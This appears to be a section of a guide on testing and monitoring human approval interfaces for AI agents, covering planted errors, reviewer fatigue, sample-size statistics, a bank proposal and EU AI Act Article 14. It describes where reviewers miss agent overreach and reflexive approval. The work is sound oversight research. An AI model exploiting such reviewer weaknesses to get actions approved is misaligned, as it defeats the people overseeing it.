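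Delaying an irreversible action can give people time to cancel it. The software might hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or keep deleted files for 30 days. A delay is more useful than a prompt when new information is likely to arrive before the action takes effect. If an agent prepares 200 emails with the wrong price, a colleague who spots the mistake in one of them can still cancel them all. If nobody looks at the waiting emails, the delay only postpones the harm. A delay is also a poor choice for urgent work, such as restoring a crashed website.

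When people can't predict what a command will do, a sandbox protects better than an approval prompt. A sandbox is an isolated workspace, like the one the Caper system uses for trial runs. It should have no access to passwords or the open internet, because undoing changes to files does not bring back leaked data. The reviewer then makes the main decision when the agent asks to copy its work into the real system.

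Some actions, such as an urgent payment to a new supplier, can't be reversed, delayed or tried out safely. These still need a prompt, and having the reviewer type the amount or the supplier's name is worth the extra seconds.

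## Testing an approval interface

To find out how many harmful actions its reviewers will stop, a team that has chosen its filter, queue and approval screen can plant known errors among ordinary requests and record what reviewers do with them. Planted errors can also make reviewers more alert, but a test that uses them only for measurement needs a different design.

### Stating which errors reviewers must catch

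The first step is to write down which errors matter and how often reviewers must stop them. A team at an online shop might decide that reviewers must stop at least 90% of requests that would delete customer data and at least 60% of wrong price quotations, while refusing no more than 10% of acceptable requests. If the team sets these limits before the test, it can't later choose whichever result makes the new design look best.

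Each limit should apply separately. If reviewers stop 95% of 80 minor errors and 40% of 20 severe ones, their overall catch rate is 84%, even though they missed 12 of the 20 severe errors.

### Building a set of planted errors

The planted errors should vary both in severity and in how hard they are to notice. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Visible in the request itself | Visible on comparison with the user's instructions | Visible only from earlier steps |
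|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate** | Deletes a folder of drafts | Emails a customer last month's price | Overwrites a colleague's recent edit |
| **Severe** | Deletes the live database | Refunds 4,000 customers instead of 40 | Sends an auditor a file built from private records |

Reviewers can look much more alert in a test with obvious planted errors than in one with subtle errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 experts to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. The experts then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, with some of the scores deliberately replaced by wrong ones. They said how far they agreed with each score and could revise their own. They disagreed with 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

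Each planted error also needs a matching harmless request that looks similar. If every planted error contains the word "delete" and few ordinary requests do, reviewers can pass the test by refusing all deletions.

Some of the errors used in the test should stay hidden from the interface's designers, who may otherwise fit the screen to the test. Anthropic tested its automated check in a similar way. The safety company Apollo Research shared one set of attacks, which Anthropic used to improve the check, and then retested the check on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic knew about.

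### Settling the right answers

Before the test, several people should independently judge every planted error without seeing any AI system's assessment of it. They should also check the ordinary requests, because some may be harmful, and refusing those should not count as a false alarm.

In EduPanel, the experts' blind ratings agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's α was 0.38, where 1 is complete agreement). A single researcher then decided the right answers after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues instead used the blind ratings as the standard, the AI's apparent benefit to expert accuracy shrank by between a third and two-thirds, but the results for planted errors barely changed. The researchers had already discarded 8 of the 34 planted scores because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside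 the video.

Judges may agree more easily on what an action does than on whether it is acceptable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, three people labelled 120 agent tools by the kind of action each could perform, such as deleting or spending, and their agreement was α = 0.88. A team can therefore have judges first agree on an action's effect and then decide whether the user authorised it, but it should still score contested items separately.

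### Assigning interfaces, order and position

Reviewers should be assigned to interfaces at random. If they choose for themselves, the most careful people may all pick the more detailed screen. Having each reviewer try both interfaces requires fewer people, but what they learn from the first may affect how they use the second, so half should start with each interface.

Each comparison should change only one thing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared its best screen with a log of the same facts, so any difference in results would have come from how the screen organised them. Comparing the screen only with a conventional prompt would not have shown whether the organisation or the extra information helped.

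Each error should appear equally often near the start, middle and end of a session. Otherwise, if a subtle error always comes last, reviewers will seem to tire. Each reviewer should also see the requests in a different random order, although the steps of each task have to stay in sequence.

### Hiding the test and making sessions long enough

Reviewers should know that the team tests them, but not which requests are tests or how many there are. The experts in EduPanel knew that the AI could be wrong, and the planted scores looked exactly like the others. Planted errors also have to be rare. In the experiment with four approval screens, half of the 12 requests were bad, which probably made participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

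Reviewers should get immediate feedback on planted test requests that are meant to improve their performance. If the requests are meant to measure performance, feedback should wait until the end of the session, because the first "that was a test" message could change how reviewers treat every later request.

The session must also last long enough that attention may fade. Testers in Anthropic's experiment did worst after 50 or more prompts, so a reasonable session for developers might contain 120 prompts with three errors, one in each block of 40. The prompts should arrive while participants do real coding work. Having them only judge requests would be quicker, but it would test a dedicated reviewer's job rather than a developer's.

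### What to record

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Separately for each severity, subtlety and third of the session |
| False alarm rate | From acceptable requests, including the harmless twins |
| Time | From when the request appears on the screen to the decision, excluding time in other windows |
| Correct reason | From a short question after some decisions |
| Final outcome | From the state of the files, messages and records when the task ends |

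A refusal counts as a catch even when the reviewer has misunderstood the request. Someone who refuses a command because it "looks slow" may approve a faster one that deletes the same files. Asking reviewers for their reasons shows how often this happens, but if they are asked only after refusals, they will learn that approving is less work. The software should ask after a random selection of approvals and refusals, and judges who don't know which interface the reviewer used should score the answers. In the experiment with four screens, comprehension rose from 57% with the conventional prompt to 82% with the best screen, which suggests that participants weren't just refusing more often.

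An approval interface can show fewer prompts yet block a smaller share of the actions that go beyond the task, so a prompt count alone can mislead the team testing it. In the user study of permission policies, people who wrote rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who decided on every action. But with rules, 148 of the 245 actions that went beyond the task still ran, 133 of them after the user had approved a prompt. Across all 113 participants, the rules blocked 20 percentage points less of this overreach than deciding on every action did. The rules did not reliably save time either, once the time spent writing them was included.

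### Noticing an error without acting on it

Experts in EduPanel disagreed with 44% of the planted errors in the AI's scores and with 10% of its correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. However, they revised only 21% of their own 312 ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% of the 960 where it was correct.

This is less of a failure than it sounds, because the experts had already given their own scores, and those who saw that the AI was wrong had good reason not to change them. Only 17% of the revisions that followed a planted error moved towards the error and away from the right answer, which is about 11 of the 312 ratings. Keeping their first answers largely protected the experts from errors they had not noticed.

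If a reviewer feels uneasy but still clicks "allow", the action runs. A test should therefore record doubts separately from decisions, for example by asking after some approvals whether anything seemed wrong. If reviewers noticed 80% of errors but stopped only 45%, a clearer screen would address the 20% they missed, but not the 35% they noticed and allowed. To stop those, reviewers might need an easier way to ask a question or defer the decision, or a manager who accepts the delay that a refusal causes.

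### How approval rates, speed and confidence mislead

A team can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the agent has improved or reviewers are catching fewer harmful requests. Suppose 4% of requests are harmful, and reviewers stop 60% of those and 6% of the acceptable ones. They approve 91.8% of all requests. If the agent improves so that only 1% of its requests are harmful, the approval rate rises to 93.5% even though the reviewers haven't changed. The rate would also rise to 93.5% if the agent stayed the same but reviewers stopped only 45% of harmful requests and 4.9% of acceptable ones.

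Decision speed is also hard to interpret. In the experiment with four screens, people decided fastest with the conventional prompt and caught the smallest share of bad requests. But they also decided faster with the best screen than with the log, and stopped at least as many bad requests. Long times can be misleading too. The code reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed probably responded more slowly because their queues were longer.

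Confidence ratings are useful only alongside accuracy. Participants in the Microsoft studies were more confident in their mistakes when they had a linked checklist, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that future work should test whether this leads to worse decisions. The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy, and lower is better. A reviewer who says "90% sure" every time scores 0.09 if 90% of their decisions are right and 0.33 if only 60% are. A reviewer who says "50%" every time scores 0.25. Participants with the conventional prompt did only slightly better than that, at 0.21, while those with the best screen scored 0.14.

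### How many reviewers a test needs

Suppose a team hopes that a new screen will raise the catch rate from the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment to 25%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, and no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none. If each reviewer sees one planted error, the number of reviewers in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

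Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% limits. The formula gives 185 reviewers per group, and a slightly more exact one gives 187, so the team needs about 190 per group, or 380 in total. The same method gives these numbers for other comparisons.

| Change to detect | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|
| Catch rate from 13.6% to 25% | 190 bad requests |
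| Catch rate from 45% to 60% | 170 bad requests |
| Catch rate from 67.5% to 75.8% | 460 bad requests |
| False alarm rate from 6% to 9% | 1,210 acceptable requests |

The third row is the difference between the log and the best screen in the experiment with four screens. That experiment had 120 bad requests per screen, about a quarter of what it needed. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated improvement was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. The fourth row requires many decisions on acceptable requests, but each reviewer makes 117 of them in a session of 120 prompts.

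To show that a new screen reduces the decline in catch rate late in a session, a team needs about four times as many planted errors as it would need to show a difference of the same number of percentage points in the overall catch rate.

### Several errors per reviewer

Giving each reviewer several errors reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion. Careful people tend to catch more of their errors and careless people fewer, so six results from one person carry less information than one result from each of six people. Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between two results from the same reviewer. It is 0 if one result gives no clue to the other, and 1 if each person catches everything or nothing. With m errors per reviewer, the number of reviewers per group becomes

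190 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

| Errors per reviewer | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| 3 | 70 | 89 | 127 |
| 6 | 40 | 64 | 111 |
| 12 | 25 | 51 | 103 |

A small pilot can give a rough value for ρ. If ρ is 0.2, a team will need at least 38 reviewers per group, however many errors each one sees. Adding errors also makes them less rare, so 12 errors in a session might raise the catch rate the team is trying to measure. About three per session is a reasonable compromise.

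Errors also vary. If 190 people all see the same dangerous command, the test measures only how well people catch that command. The team should spread the test over a few dozen errors and use a statistical model that allows for differences between errors and between people, as the experiment with four screens did.

### What a perfect score proves

Reviewers may catch every planted error in a small test, which doesn't mean that they never miss any. If they catch all n errors, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is

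1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If reviewers catch 10 errors out of 10, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. After 30 out of 30, it could be as high as 9.5%, and after 100 out of 100, 3%. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of severe errors, a team needs 59 trials without a miss, or 93 trials if there is one miss. To show that they miss fewer than 1%, it needs 299 trials without a miss.

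This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If three excellent reviewers made all sixty catches, the result is little evidence of how well the rest of the staff would do. The limit also applies only to errors like the planted ones, so catching every planted deletion is no evidence that reviewers would catch leaks.

### From the laboratory to real work

People in a test may have less to lose than at work, as Anthropic's testers did, or may try harder because someone is watching. Real queues also contain fewer errors than test queues, and radiologists missed far more cancers in clinical work than in a test session. A test is therefore better for choosing between two screens than for predicting how many harmful actions a company's staff will stop.

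A new layout can attract attention because it is new, so a screen that does better in a test may lose its advantage after a few weeks of use. Before releasing a screen to everyone, a team could give it to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers for a month or two and plant the same errors in both groups' real queues. If the new screen's advantage in catching those errors has shrunk by the last week, novelty probably accounted for part of it.

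### Monitoring after release

Planted errors should continue at a low rate, and the software should block any that a reviewer approves. Planting two a day gives about 40 a month. If reviewers catch 24 of those, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Planting 24 a day would reduce that margin to about 4 points.

Planted errors test only for dangers someone has thought of, so a second person should also re-review a sample of real decisions without seeing the first reviewer's answer. In the earlier example of 109 flagged actions a day, a reviewer who stops 60% of the nine harmful ones approves about 98 actions, of which 3.6 are harmful. If a colleague re-reviews 20 of these approvals a day and also catches 60% of the harmful ones, they will find about nine real misses a month. The true number of misses is higher, especially if both people overlook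 the same things.

Yu and colleagues recommend auditing long runs of approvals by one reviewer and showing reviewers how their own approval rate changes, alongside data on later defects. What counts as a long run depends on the queue's usual approval rate. At a rate of 97%, any given 50 decisions have a 22% chance of all being approvals, so an alarm at 50 would mostly flag ordinary work.

Reviewers' written comments are not a reliable early warning. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of the same 400 code reviewers, measured the variety of words in their comments, the amount of technical detail and two similar features. None fell steadily as approvals rose, and changes in the approval rate tended to come before changes in technical detail. A program that compared the meaning of comments could tell with 66% accuracy whether a group of five comments came from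 the earlier or later half of a person's comments, but always guessing "later" would have been 55% accurate. A change in what people write about also doesn't show that they review less well.

The team should decide before release what will make it change the design.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| A reviewer approves a severe planted error | Find out what they saw and understood |
| Reviewers catch 17 or fewer of 40 planted errors in a month, when 24 is normal | Run a larger test, then adjust session length or the screen |
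| False alarms double | Check for recent changes to the filter or the agent |
| The agent gets a new model, tool or permission | Repeat the test for the kinds of error this could affect |
| A harmful action passes review | Add a version of it to the planted errors |

The second trigger would go off by chance in about 2% of months. But if the catch rate had fallen to 45%, it would go off in fewer than half of the following months. Adding up results over a quarter makes smaller declines detectable but delays the warning.

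### A proposal for financial services

Banks may come under pressure to prove that their reviewers check an agent's actions before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document that states what an agent may do, how independently it acts and what evidence supports this. Several of the paper's authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and Hsu formerly headed the US agency that supervises national banks.

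The proposal has five levels of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every important action and sees exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If the approval logs show that people consistently accept actions by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even if the software's settings require approval. For example, a bank's loan agent that pauses before each change to a customer's file could lose its T2 status if reviewers routinely approve the changes without reading them.

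To test an approval interface, Hsu and colleagues would measure how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject actions, and check whether the screen shows what will change. They would also sample the quality of reviews and plant materially wrong actions that the software intercepts. These last two checks deserve the most weight because approval times and rejection rates are easy to misread.

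Some requirements in the proposal are pass-or-fail limits, so a good average can't make up for failing one. In its worked examples, the evidence expires after a month or as soon as the model, tools or controls change materially. That timetable is demanding for a small team, because 40 planted errors a month are too few to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 70% with much confidence.

The proposal is a working draft from September 2026, and nobody has yet shown where to draw the line between careful and reflexive approval. Hsu and colleagues list this among their open questions, along with whether complacency tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. They also call for safeguards against using the results to punish reviewers.

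### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The law doesn't prescribe a test like the one described here. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that ranks job applicants would probably be covered, while most coding agents would not.

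The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

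Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since the experts in EduPanel knew the AI could be wrong and still failed to object to more than half of the planted errors. A company would have a stronger case that its oversight is effective if it measured catch rates and false alarm rates.

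The requirement does not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.
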